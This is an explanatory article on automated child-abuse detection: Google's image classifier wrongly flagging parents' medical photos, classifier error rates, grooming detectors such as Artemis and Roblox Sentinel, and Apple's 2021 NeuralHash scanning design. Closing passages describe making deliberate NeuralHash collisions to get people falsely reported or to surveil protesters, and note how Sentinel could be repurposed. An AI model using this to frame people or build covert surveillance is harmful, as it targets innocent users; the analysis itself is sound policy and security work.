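The same thing happened to a father in Houston, Cassio, a day after Mark's troubles began. A paediatrician had asked for pictures of his son's infection. Cassio's phone backed them up to Google Photos, and he sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. A detective called him in that autumn and quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician, but Google kept the account closed. According to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, Hill later said that neither father recovered his account, though one retrieved some of the data Google had given to the police.

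### Why human review did not correct the mistake

A reviewer can catch many of a model's errors. Gutfeter and colleagues trained a separate detector for intimate body parts that sometimes confused them with armpits, lips or fingers, and a person would dismiss most such flags at a glance. But Google's reviewers were judging the same picture as the software, and the explanation that showed it was innocent was in a conversation with a nurse.

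A Google spokeswoman told Hill afterwards that the company stood by its decisions even though the police had cleared both men. The police had asked whether anyone had committed a crime, but Google was also applying its own rules. A customer service representative told Cassio that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's terms. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies these offences, agreed with the police that medical images do not qualify as CSAM because people take them for nonsexual reasons. She suspected that Google found it easier to turn such customers away than to decide which photographs of children are appropriate.

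Reviewers probably also had more incentive to confirm a flagged picture as abuse than to clear it. Clearing a picture of real abuse could leave a child with the abuser, and reviewers never see the consequences of wrongly confirming a family photograph.

### The case for looking anyway

The strongest argument for classifiers is that they can help find abused children whom nobody has yet identified. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, said in Safe Online's *AI CSAM Classifier* that such tools find new material that could show a child who is still being abused, for whom "time is precious". NCMEC alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims in 2021. The two boys were among them, so the total includes at least two false alarms, but nobody suggests that most of the others were false alarms too. Fallon McNulty, who managed the CyberTipline, described Google's ability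 to spot new images as an example of the system working as it should.

Google says that it scans only after a user takes an action such as backing up a phone, and that specialists confirm every new image before reporting it. Suzanne Haney, who chaired the American Academy of Pediatrics' council on child abuse, praised the company's efforts. She advised parents not to photograph their children's genitals, even when a doctor asks, and to delete any such pictures immediately.

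These arguments justify looking for new images better than they justify what Google did next. Google could have restored Mark's account after the police cleared him without making the classifier any worse at finding abused children. Although a decision not to prosecute does not prove a picture harmless, the police had seen everything Google had on Mark, and Cassio's detective had also seen the paediatrician's messages.

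### Closed accounts and failed appeals

Mark lost more than a decade of email, contacts and photos, including the record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, so he could not get the security codes he needed to sign in to other companies' services. Cassio was buying a house when his email stopped working, and his mortgage broker became suspicious. Mark considered suing Google but decided it was probably not worth the $7,000 cost.

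Later cases suggest that a reporter's inquiry worked better than an appeal. A mother in Colorado lost her account after her nine-year-old used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. Google restored it four months later, after The Times raised the case, according to Hill's follow-up article, excerpted on Michael Tsai's blog in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023). In Australia, Jennifer Watkins's seven-year-old son filmed his bottom on a classmate's dare and posted the video on YouTube through her account. Google's systems flagged it within minutes, and an employee confirmed the flag. Google rejected her appeals for more than a month, then restored the account the day after a reporter asked about it, according to a 2023 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald.

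By then Google had changed the process. In October 2022 Jasper promised more detailed reasons for suspensions and said users would be able to submit documents from independent professionals or the police. Google now allows two appeals and may issue a warning or restrict some services instead of closing the whole account. These are improvements, but Mark had already sent in a police report, and Watkins's case came after the promised changes.

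Google reinstated 10 accounts after 297 appeals in 2023 and 19 after 216 appeals in 2024, according to figures for messaging and email services in the EU in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). These low rates could mean that Google was nearly always right, or that its appeals seldom uncover a mistake. Google suspended about 270,000 accounts worldwide in the first half of 2022. If it was wrong about one in a thousand, it would have wrongly suspended 270 people in six months.

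### How accurate are image classifiers?

Google told the Commission that human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items (0.54%) its software flagged in the EU in 2024, but these figures cover only hash matching. Yubo, a social app, reported error rates of 20% in 2023 and 13% in 2024 for new CSAM and grooming together. Both companies count an error only when a reviewer rejects a flag, so Mark's photographs would count as correct detections because Google's reviewers confirmed them.

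Thorn says it can set its classifier to 99% precision, which the Commission equates with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be true only if roughly one in ten of the test images is CSAM. CSAM is far rarer on real services. In 2024, Microsoft identified about 2.7 items as CSAM in every million it processed. At that prevalence, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent files would raise about 370 false alarms for each true one.

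Thorn's customers evidently do better than a 0.1% false positive rate. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that they processed 415.4 billion files in 2025 and that the classifier flagged about 3.84 million as possible new CSAM. That is about nine files in a million, so even if every flag had been wrong, the false positive rate across all the files would have been about 0.001%. Either customers set much stricter thresholds or they ran the classifier on only some of their files. Thorn does not say how many flags moderators confirmed. Kevin Guo, chief executive of Hive, which distributes Thorn's classifier, would not give Ars Technica error statistics for *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024). He said only that platforms would not want a tool that was wrong 99 times out of 100.

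Researchers without access to abuse images can test parts of the task, such as deciding whether a picture shows a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), a study of removing images of children from the data used to train image generators, measured the best available methods for detecting children on two sets of web images.

| Test set | Method uses | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
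|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M-10k, captioned web pictures | Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M-10k, captioned web pictures | Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face-2k, pictures of faces | Image only | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face-2k, pictures of faces | Image and caption | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

Adding the caption finds more children but wrongly flags many more adults and empty scenes. Children appear in roughly one in six pictures in the first set and one in eight in the second, so precision would be far lower on a service where they were rarer.

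The other part is deciding whether a picture is sexually explicit. Gutfeter and colleagues' preferred model correctly classified 90.17% of the hotline's test images, which were a hard test because nearly half of the neutral ones contained nudity or mild erotica. It wrongly flagged about 0.8% of a separate set of ordinary photographs. An early version mistook people eating and close-ups of hands for sexual content until the researchers added more ordinary pictures to the training data. A complete detector would combine this model with one that estimates age. The age model wouldn't prevent a parent's photograph from being flagged, because it would correctly identify a child, so the result would depend on the judgement about sexual content.

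Gutfeter and colleagues could not look at the illegal images. They sent their models to an isolated server, received totals back, and assumed that some of the labels were wrong. Only 3% of the people marked in the images were boys, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model works on them. Outsiders know even less about the commercial tools, and cannot measure how much new CSAM the tools miss or check whether the images a company calls confirmed really are abuse.

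This also makes it harder to tell whether a classifier has stayed on its original target. An auditor with legal access can check a hash list entry by entry, but a classifier's target depends on all its training examples together. Google's policy lets it keep reported images for as long as it needs them to improve detection. If it trained the classifier on Mark's photographs, the classifier would have learned to treat similar pictures as abuse, but nobody outside Google can check whether this happened. A hotline that may lawfully hold the material could run companies' classifiers on its own images and publish the results, much as the Polish hotline did for its researchers.

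### What AI-generated images change

Classifiers matter more as AI-generated images become more common, because new images are not yet on any hash list. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That is still few compared with the more than 300,000 files the Foundation added to its hash list in 2025.

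NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 total is misleading. It includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon about training data, which came from matching against known CSAM, as a researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out. Amazon (2026) reports that people at the company later reviewed the 1,098,047 flagged items and found that 99.60% were false positives, leaving 4,376 confirmed. Matching is usually the more reliable method, but here it produced the kind of result that Guo said no platform would accept. Of the remaining reports, just over 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, and more than 30,000 concerned people who had tried to make them by uploading a file.

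Nobody has shown publicly how well the main classifiers recognise generated images. The Polish results are a reason for caution, since a model trained on one kind of picture did much worse on another. Even when a classifier correctly flags a generated image, police may spend time looking for a child who does not exist while a real one waits for help. They may also dismiss an obviously artificial image that has a real victim, since offenders use "nudifying" apps to turn ordinary photographs of real children into explicit ones.

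### What the picture leaves out

Facebook's data scientists studied a small sample of users the company had flagged for sharing inappropriate images of children, and judged that more than 75% showed no malicious intent. Some were teenage couples sharing pictures of themselves, and others had passed on a crude joke. A picture may not show whether anyone was forced, so training the model on more images would not solve this.

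Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several large technology companies, told The Times that paedophiles collect and share photographs that parents took innocently. The same photograph can be in both a parent's account and an abuser's collection, so clearing the parent does not settle how a company should treat every copy.

A company could look for the missing context in the rest of the account, but it would then be searching more of the private files of someone who may have done nothing wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that Google's employees had gone through all of Mark's family photographs. The search did not help him, because it turned up the video that Google then held against him.

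Asking the user first would be less intrusive. A mistaken warning shown only to the person using the device does less harm than a mistaken report to the police, which is hard to take back, and Cassio could have produced his paediatrician's messages on the first day. But a question would also alert a real abuser, who could delete evidence or threaten the child. Google could prevent the deletion by freezing the account while it waited for an answer, but it could not prevent the threats. Reporting first is probably right when a picture suggests a child is in immediate danger. Google had less excuse for refusing to reconsider once a parent had answered.

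## Detecting grooming in chat: from Project Artemis to Roblox Sentinel

Google's classifier flagged Mark's photographs, but the explanation for them was in a separate conversation. Software that looks for grooming has to analyse the conversation itself. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of research up to December 2025, describes grooming as a process that begins with building a relationship and moves through emotional manipulation and the testing of boundaries to sexual demands. The early stages look like two people getting to know each other.

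A question like "Where are you from?" is ordinary between two ten-year-olds but more worrying when an adult asks a child, and detection software often has to guess users' ages. Filters for swearing or abuse read one line or a few lines at a time. Matt Kaufman, chief safety officer of Roblox, an online games platform popular with children, told the Associated Press that this was too limited to detect grooming, TechSpot reported in 2025.

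Developers also have few examples to learn from, because confirmed grooming chats are records of crimes against children, and the police forces and companies that hold them can rarely share them.

### The 2012 competition and its decoys

Most academic work has relied on substitute data. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), a text-analysis competition, gave entrants a large set of chat logs and asked them to identify the predators and the lines most distinctive of predatory behaviour. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, a paper by one team of entrants, reports that the training data held 66,914 conversations among 97,671 users, of whom the organisers had labelled 142 (0.15%) as predators. The organisers gave no guidelines on which lines counted as grooming, so the team built its own dictionary of phrases from a published account of how grooming proceeds. The winning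 team, led by Esaú Villatoro-Tello, identified predators with 98% precision and 79% recall.

The grooming chats came from Perverted Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children online and published their conversations with real predators. The ordinary chats came from other sources, including Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. Some of the ordinary chats were sexual conversations between consenting adults, which made the test harder.

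Even so, this setup probably makes a detector look better than it is. A volunteer wants the adult to keep talking until there is enough evidence, whereas a child may get bored or frightened, or change the subject. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) cites earlier findings that the language differs between chats with real victims, police officers and decoys, and warns that models trained on stings may generalise badly. The two kinds of chat also came from different websites, so a model may partly learn to tell the websites apart.

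A newer dataset, PANC, has the cruder problem of a large difference in length, because it combines PAN's ordinary chats with full transcripts of predators' conversations. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses a PANC test set in which the grooming chats average 2,050 messages and the ordinary ones 36. A rule that flagged every chat longer than 200 messages would probably do quite well on this test set, but it would be useless on a service where friends talk every day for years.

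### Raising the alarm in time

Detecting a predator from a finished conversation helps the police but may come too late for the child. An, Ryu and colleagues therefore trained a language model to read a chat one message at a time and decide after each one whether to raise the alarm. Earlier systems learned from labels on whole chats, so they treated the harmless parts of grooming conversations as dangerous and raised false alarms in normal ones. The new model learned from labels on individual messages. Exchanging personal information counted as harmless, because ordinary friends do it too, while introducing sexual topics and moving towards a meeting counted as risky.

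The training rewarded an alarm on a risky message, more so if it came early, and penalised an alarm on a harmless one. The model also earned the full reward for staying silent through an ordinary chat and the full penalty for missing a grooming chat altogether. To compare systems, the researchers used a score that combines accuracy with speed:

$$F_{\text{latency}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\times\bigl(1-\operatorname{median}\,\text{penalty}(l)\bigr),\qquad \text{penalty}(l) = -1+\frac{2}{1+e^{-p(l-1)}}$$

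Here *P* is precision, *R* is recall and *l* is the number of messages before a correct alarm. The constant *p* sets how fast the penalty grows. An alarm after the first message carries no penalty, and a very late one cuts the score almost to zero. The new method clearly beat the previous best system on the PANC data.

How useful that is on a real service depends on how common grooming is among its chats. The full test set contains 69 grooming chats among 11,802. Following earlier work, the researchers also built a smaller set with ten ordinary chats for each grooming chat. A hypothetical detector that found 62 of the 69 and wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary chats would have a precision of about 90% on the smaller set and about 35% on the full one. Its precision would be lower still on a real service, where grooming is presumably much rarer.

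An, Silva and colleagues note that most models learn from English data and may miss grooming, or wrongly flag it, in other languages and cultures. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) tested models that represent the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers. It compared their risk grades with human judgements for chats involving real victims, police officers and decoys, and found that the trained models missed cases in which the adult spoke indirectly. Today's large language models would probably understand hints better, but researchers would still lack enough chats with real children to measure the improvement.

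### Project Artemis

Companies began using such software long before the research settled these problems. In November 2018, engineers from Microsoft, Facebook, Google, Snap and Twitter spent two days analysing thousands of conversations for the patterns predators use, according to UKAuthority's *Home Office launches anti child grooming tool*. Hany Farid, who had earlier worked on PhotoDNA, then led a group that included Microsoft, Roblox, the messaging app Kik, The Meet Group and Thorn in developing the prototype, called Project Artemis. From January 2020, Thorn licensed it free to qualifying companies that offered chat, according to Engadget's *Microsoft releases a free tool to fight online child abuse* (2020). Microsoft had used the underlying techniques on its Xbox Live gaming service for years and was considering using them on Skype next, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's new tech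 scans online chats to catch child predators* (2020).

Microsoft's *Detecting online child grooming for sexual purposes* describes software that checks a past conversation against a common set of phrase rules, recording a 1 for each rule the text fits and a 0 for each it doesn't. In Microsoft's example, one person asks how old the other is, the other answers "12", and the exchange fits two of four rules. Algorithms combine these results with other features of the conversation and information about the accounts to infer how old each person is, what is going on between them (a relationship, sexual talk, a request for pictures, a plan to meet) and whether someone is trying to hide it. The software then produces a risk score, and each company chooses the score above which its moderators read the conversation.

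Microsoft also drew up a scale of seriousness. It rates anything between two adults as "not an issue", and two children arranging to meet as risky but no major concern. If an adult arranges to meet a child, it rates the risk as extreme when the software has inferred at least one of the ages, and imminent when both are known. The ranking therefore depends heavily on age, which people online often lie about and which may not be clear from a few lines of text.

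After the tool flags a conversation, a moderator reads it and decides whether it is grooming. If Microsoft's staff conclude that it is, Microsoft reports it to NCMEC and acts against the account, and the user can appeal. At launch, Microsoft called the tool "by no means a panacea". The company has since removed the text of its 2020 announcement as out of date.

Thorn later built a text classifier. *New Technology to Help Companies Keep Young People Safe* describes a model that sorts messages into categories, such as exposing a child to sexual material or seeking to meet a minor in person, and also scores the whole conversation. This is probably more useful to a moderator than a single score, because it shows which part of the conversation to look at.

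### Where "88% accurate" comes from

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order companies to look for grooming in messages. In its impact assessment, the Commission said Microsoft had reported 88% accuracy for the Artemis tool. Others soon repeated the figure, including the children's charity Terre des Hommes, which described it in *Grooming and Detecting It* as the accuracy before human review.

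Microsoft "recommends against reliance on this figure when discussing EU policy", according to *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online* by CRIN, a children's rights organisation. The company explained that the figure concerned "a single English-language technique trained on a small data set" of known grooming cases. No independent researcher had reviewed it. The figure was part of the case for a law covering 24 official languages.

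Even a careful measurement of accuracy would have been the wrong number for this debate. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{true alarms}+\text{correct silences}}{\text{all conversations}}$$

A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.85% accurate on PAN's training data but would catch no predators. The 88% figure also doesn't show whether the other 12% were missed victims, innocent people wrongly flagged, or both. If the tool missed 12% of grooming conversations and flagged 12% of innocent ones, and one conversation in a thousand were grooming, fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be grooming.

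The Commission appears to have expected much higher precision. Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the law, reported in *Leak on chat control* that a leaked record showed the Commission predicting that one in ten flagged conversations would be false positives, a precision of 90%. To reach that at the same prevalence, a tool with 88% recall could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 innocent conversations. Nothing published about Artemis supports a rate that low.

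The European Commission (2023) gave a still higher figure in an infographic for the public, writing that the accuracy of existing technologies "can reach 99.9%". The material covered new images and grooming together and named Artemis among the tools. The same number appears in the impact assessment as the precision Thorn gave for its image classifier, so it almost certainly does not measure grooming detection.

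Opponents have produced weak numbers too. CRIN cites technologists who doubt that software can get error rates for text much below 5 to 10%, and calculates that a billion messages a day would then produce 50 to 100 million false alarms. This calculation treats each message as a separate decision, but Artemis rates whole conversations and a company can set a high threshold for flagging them. The real number of flags could therefore be far smaller, though a high threshold would also miss more abuse. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2023), says more cautiously that tools for detecting grooming and new images are of "substantially lower accuracy" than those that match known images.

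Three years of required reporting under the EU's temporary rules haven't settled the matter. According to Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*, Microsoft told the Commission that its data were insufficient to calculate an error rate.

### Roblox Sentinel

Roblox helped to develop Artemis and later built a detector of its own, Sentinel. It has run on the platform since late 2024, and the company released the code in August 2025. More than 111 million people used Roblox each day at that time and sent an average of 6.1 billion chat messages. Roblox (2025) describes how the system works:

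1. *Collecting examples.* Roblox keeps two sets of past chats. One comes from users with a long, clean record, so that the software learns the platform's slang. The other holds about 13,000 snippets from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment.
2. *Scoring each message.* The software captures chat in one-minute snapshots and turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then measures whether that vector lies closer to the harmful examples or the ordinary ones, and drops messages that resemble neither.
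3. *Looking for a pattern.* It gathers a user's scores over time and checks whether a few high ones stand out from the rest.
4. *Sending the case to a person.* If the pattern is strong enough, trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, investigate.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

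Averaging a user's scores would hide an adult who sends many friendly messages and a few dangerous ones, so Sentinel uses skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of numbers is. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ with mean *s̄* and standard deviation *σ*, the usual definition is:

$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma}\right)^{3}$$

Suppose one user sends 100 messages, of which 95 score 0 and five score 1. Another sends 100 messages, of which half score 0 and half score 0.1. Both average 0.05, but the skewness is about 4.1 for the first user and 0 for the second. Sending ten times as many messages with the same mix of scores would leave the skewness unchanged, so users do not get a higher result just for writing more.

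In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send NCMEC about 1,200 reports of possible attempts at child exploitation. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this approach, and says it often acted before anyone could have complained. If so, that is valuable, because a child who believes the other person is a friend has no reason to complain.

The figures are much less informative about errors. They amount to roughly one report for every 900 million messages, which could mean that grooming is rare on Roblox or that Sentinel misses most of it. Roblox did not publish the number of flags its analysts rejected, or how many reports led to an arrest. The number of rejected flags is probably large by design, because the documentation for Roblox's *Sentinel* describes software that puts recall ahead of precision and produces candidates for closer investigation. When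 a flag is wrong, an analyst reads an innocent person's chats, but the harm is fairly small if the analyst then rejects the flag.

The analysts' decisions also go back into the examples. This lets the system keep up as offenders change their behaviour, but an analyst's mistakes would go in too.

Roblox released Sentinel while facing lawsuits over child safety. One, in Iowa, claimed that the platform's design made children "easy prey for pedophiles", as The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) reported. Los Angeles County's *People v. Roblox* alleges that for years the company let children open accounts without age checks or parental involvement and let strangers find and contact them. These are allegations, and Roblox points to its chat filters, its ban on sending images in chat and its newer age estimation. But the county has a fair point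 about priorities, because a setting that stops a stranger from reaching a child protects the child better than software that notices the grooming. An, Silva and colleagues make a similar criticism of researchers. About 73% of the computing studies they reviewed concern detection and 16% concern education, and they argue that detection alone is not enough.

### Training the software on other intentions

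Grooming detection is more worrying than hash matching for anyone concerned about surveillance, because it processes everyone's messages to infer intent rather than identifying particular pictures. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, concluded that general analysis of text for grooming would be excessive even if the software looked only for set indicators, and that it might affect the core of the right to privacy.

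Sentinel would be easy to repurpose. Roblox's documentation presents it as a library for finding "extremely rare classes of text", and InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* (2025) notes that it suits many uses. If somebody replaced the 13,000 snippets of child endangerment with messages from people who had organised strikes or protests, the same code would rank users by how much they sounded like organisers. A police force that had seized activists' phones would already have such messages. Researchers have long used related methods for good purposes, such as looking for early signs of depression, self-harm and anorexia in what people write, which shows that the technique depends little on what it is used to find.

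Human review would be only a partial check, because a government that openly demanded a detector for extremism would set up a separate queue with its own staff. Releasing the code doesn't help much either, because the code doesn't show which examples an operator has loaded. Roblox plans to extend Sentinel to images, video and other behaviour, which would widen what it analyses without changing its purpose. Nobody has shown that either Sentinel or Artemis has been used to look for political views.

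Some supporters of detection use arguments that would apply beyond child abuse. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child protection organisations, warns against a "black hole where any type of crime is able to unfold undetected", which, taken literally, is an argument for looking for every type of crime.

Its narrower argument, that a rule keeping detection out of private messages would miss much of the abuse, is much stronger. According to ECLAG, two thirds of children who received sexually explicit material online received it through private messages. The European Commission says that most of the grooming reports NCMEC received in 2022 came from companies' own detection in messaging services. The behavioural signals that Levy and Robinson described can lead to a warning or a block, including on encrypted services, but seldom to an arrest.

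Defenders of Sentinel can also argue that Roblox is a suitable place for it. Many of the platform's users are children, its chat is not end-to-end encrypted, and the company already filters every message and tells users so. An adult who talks to strangers' children there has little claim to confidentiality, and a child has much to gain if somebody notices grooming. The industry's own research supports starting in such places. Tech Coalition's *Online Grooming* notes that offenders move children from one platform to another, so a single company may never see the whole exchange. A games platform may see the beginning, before the conversation moves somewhere encrypted.

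This defence is convincing for Roblox but much less so for Skype, where Microsoft considered using Artemis and where most conversations were between relatives, friends or colleagues who did not expect a moderator. European law doesn't make this distinction. The temporary rules that the EU renewed in 2026 let messaging companies analyse text for grooming regardless of how much children use the service, though they exempt end-to-end encrypted chats, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*.

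## Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on the phone

Google could search Mark's photographs, and Roblox can search its chat, because both companies can read what their users store or send. In August 2021 Apple proposed to find known CSAM in its customers' photo libraries while learning nothing about their other pictures, by doing part of the scanning on their phones. Abelson and colleagues describe this as the first production system for client-side scanning and note that it could have reached more than a billion devices. Apple paused the plan a month later and dropped it in 2022, so nobody knows how it would have performed on real accounts. Apple published the design in unusual detail, and aimed to let users rely on the scanner without having to trust Apple or any one government.

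### From a photo to a report

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) announced the scanner along with new safety advice from the Siri assistant and a feature that would warn children about nudity without sending Apple any information. The scanner would start in the United States and check only photos bound for iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library. If a customer turned iCloud Photos off, the phone would not hash any photos. Otherwise, the scanner would also check the photos already in the library.

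Apple planned to build its list from hashes supplied by NCMEC and similar organisations abroad. In a review of how the system might be attacked, Apple (2021) assumed that any of these organisations might supply the hash of a lawful picture, by mistake or because a government had forced it to. Apple would therefore keep a hash only if at least two organisations under different governments had submitted it independently. It would scramble the remaining hashes with a secret number that never left its servers, and build the same scrambled list into the operating system for every customer. It also promised to publish a short fingerprint of each version of the list, which users could compare with the one on their phone. An auditor could confirm that Apple had used only the organisations' submissions.

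A program called NeuralHash would compute each photo's perceptual hash on the phone. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A neural network reduces the photo to 128 numbers. It is trained to give similar outputs for altered copies of one picture and dissimilar outputs for different pictures. A second step turns the 128 numbers into a string of 96 ones and zeros. PhotoDNA accepts a near match, but two NeuralHashes match only if all 96 digits agree.

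NeuralHash finds only copies, so Mark's photographs, which were on no list, would not have set it off.

### How Apple would learn only about matches

If the phone could tell which photos matched, anyone could use it to test pictures against the list of known abuse images. If Apple received every photo's hash, it would learn about every photo. Private set intersection avoids both problems by using protocols that let two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's version.

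Apple's servers hold a secret number *α*. For each listed hash *x*, Apple computes a point *H*(*x*) on an elliptic curve, whose points anyone can add together or multiply by a whole number, though nobody can feasibly recover the multiplier afterwards. It stores *αH*(*x*) in the phone's list. It also gives the phone *L* = *αG*, where *G* is a fixed public point. For a photo with hash *y*, the phone looks up the entry *P* at the place where *y* would be, picks two random numbers *β* and *γ*, and computes:

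$$Q=\beta H(y)+\gamma G,\qquad S=\beta P+\gamma L$$

It locks a small file, which Apple calls a safety voucher, with a key made from *S*, and uploads the voucher and *Q* with the photo. The server multiplies *Q* by its secret number:

$$\alpha Q=\beta\,\alpha H(y)+\gamma\,\alpha G=\beta\,\alpha H(y)+\gamma L$$

If *y* is on the list, then *P* = *αH*(*y*), so *αQ* equals *S* and the server has the key. Otherwise *S* looks like random noise to the server, which cannot decrypt the voucher. The phone does the same calculation either way, and without *α* it cannot tell whether *y* is on the list.

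One match would still not let Apple see anything. Each voucher has a second, inner layer that contains the photo's NeuralHash and a low-resolution copy of the picture. One key per account opens all the inner layers, and the phone splits that key into shares and puts one in each voucher. Apple's example is a key split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten. Any ten shares are enough to rebuild the key, but nine reveal nothing about it. The method is similar to drawing a line through points on a graph. Two points fix a straight line, but a line through only one point could cross the axis anywhere. If the key is the point where the line crosses the axis, and the line is replaced by a curve that takes 30 points to fix, Apple learns nothing about the key from 29 matches. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains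 that this creates a threshold version of the protocol, which reveals the matches only when there are enough of them.

Apple's server could still count the vouchers whose outer layers it opened, so a customer with 12 matches would stand out even if Apple could not see the pictures. To prevent this, the phone would sometimes replace a real voucher with a dummy filled with random data. Below the threshold, Apple could not tell dummies from matches.

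Apple expected to set the threshold at 30 matches. Once an account passed it, Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers and access the low-resolution copies. The servers would then check those copies against the list again, using a perceptual hash other than NeuralHash that was computed only there. If the copies matched again, an Apple employee would look at them. If they were CSAM, the employee would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, and the customer could appeal.

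A high threshold would also have weakened child protection. Apple would never have learned of someone who kept 20 listed pictures, and it would have missed new material however much of it an account held. People who trade abuse images often hold hundreds or thousands, as Farid points out, so Apple would probably still have found many of them.

### One account in a trillion

Apple compared 100 million photos that were not CSAM with NCMEC's list and got three false matches. It got none from about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. If PhotoDNA's famous figure were right, one innocent picture in 4,000 would match NCMEC's present list, a far higher rate than Apple found. But Apple chose its own test photos, and the 2021 list may have been much shorter.

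Apple then assumed a higher false match rate for real photos, one in a million, and promised to set a threshold that kept the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives that as the chance per year.

The calculation behind the promise is short. Suppose a library holds *n* innocent photos and each has a chance *q* of matching by accident. The expected number of accidental matches is *λ* = *nq*. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least *t* of them is very nearly:

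$$P(\text{at least }t\text{ matches})=1-\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}$$

With *q* at one in a million, the results are:

| Matches needed | Library of 10,000 photos | Library of 1 million photos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% | about 63% |
| 5 | about one in 1.2 trillion | about one in 270 |
| 10 | less than one in 10²⁶ | about one in 9 million |
| 30 | less than one in 10⁹² | less than one in 10³² |

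If Apple had flagged accounts after a single match, a billion accounts with 10,000 photos each would have produced about ten million wrongly flagged accounts at the rate Apple assumed, one false match in a million photos, and about 300,000 at the rate it measured. For libraries of this size, a threshold of five matches would have met Apple's target of a one-in-a-trillion risk of wrongly flagging an account. The threshold of 30 makes sense only for very large libraries, because at the assumed rate an account would need about 5.8 million photos before its risk reached one in a trillion. That fits Apple's explanation that it had assumed every library was larger than the largest one it stored.

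The threshold also makes the measured error rate matter much less than it seems to. Open Privacy, a Canadian nonprofit, objected that nothing was known about the photos in Apple's main test. The pornography test was also too small to show much, because zero matches in 500,000 images is compatible with an error rate of one in 170,000, about six times worse than Apple's assumed worst case. But even if the true rate were one in 10,000, an ordinary library of 10,000 photos would have the same tiny risk of wrongly reaching the threshold as the million-photo library in the table.

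Whether the accidental matches are independent matters much more. If a parent holds down the shutter and takes 40 nearly identical pictures of a child on a swing, and one of them matches by accident, most of the others probably will too, because NeuralHash is supposed to give near-copies the same hash. Unless Apple counted such a burst only once, one accident would be enough to pass the threshold of 30. A customer with 100 bursts would then face a risk of roughly 100 in a million, or one in 10,000, instead of one in a trillion. Open Privacy made the related point that NeuralHash might handle some kinds of images worse than others, in which case a customer with a library full of those images would have many accidental matches. Something similar happened with PhotoDNA in the Leuven test, where the false matches came from portraits.

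These examples show that the "one in a trillion" figure came from a model of accidental matches, not from measurement. The model didn't account for people who produce false matches on purpose. The examples don't show that Apple's system would have flagged many innocent people, since the second hash and the reviewer would still have had to confirm the matches.

### Collisions

Researchers found a pre-release copy of NeuralHash in software that Apple had already shipped and recovered it that August. Within 48 hours of its publication, according to Abelson and colleagues, people had made several pairs of different pictures with the same hash and had published tools for making more. Others found two pairs in ImageNet, a large public collection of images, that shared a hash by accident. Such accidental matches were expected, because Apple had reported a few itself. The deliberately made pairs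 were more serious, because they meant that an attacker could produce false matches at will.

Struppek and colleagues made a stand-in list from the hashes of 20,580 pictures of dogs and tried to alter 10,000 unrelated pictures to match it. They succeeded with about 90%, often with changes that people would hardly notice. They also found that altering a picture can change its hash so that it no longer matches the original, and that a hash can be used to infer something about what its picture shows. They concluded that hashing with neural networks was not ready for client-side scanning.

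The paper suggests two ways to exploit the collisions. Someone could send many people innocuous pictures that match the list, to overwhelm Apple's reviewers with false alarms or to get an enemy reported. Or a government could alter protest pictures to match the list, circulate them among its opponents and see whose phones had matches, without changing the list.

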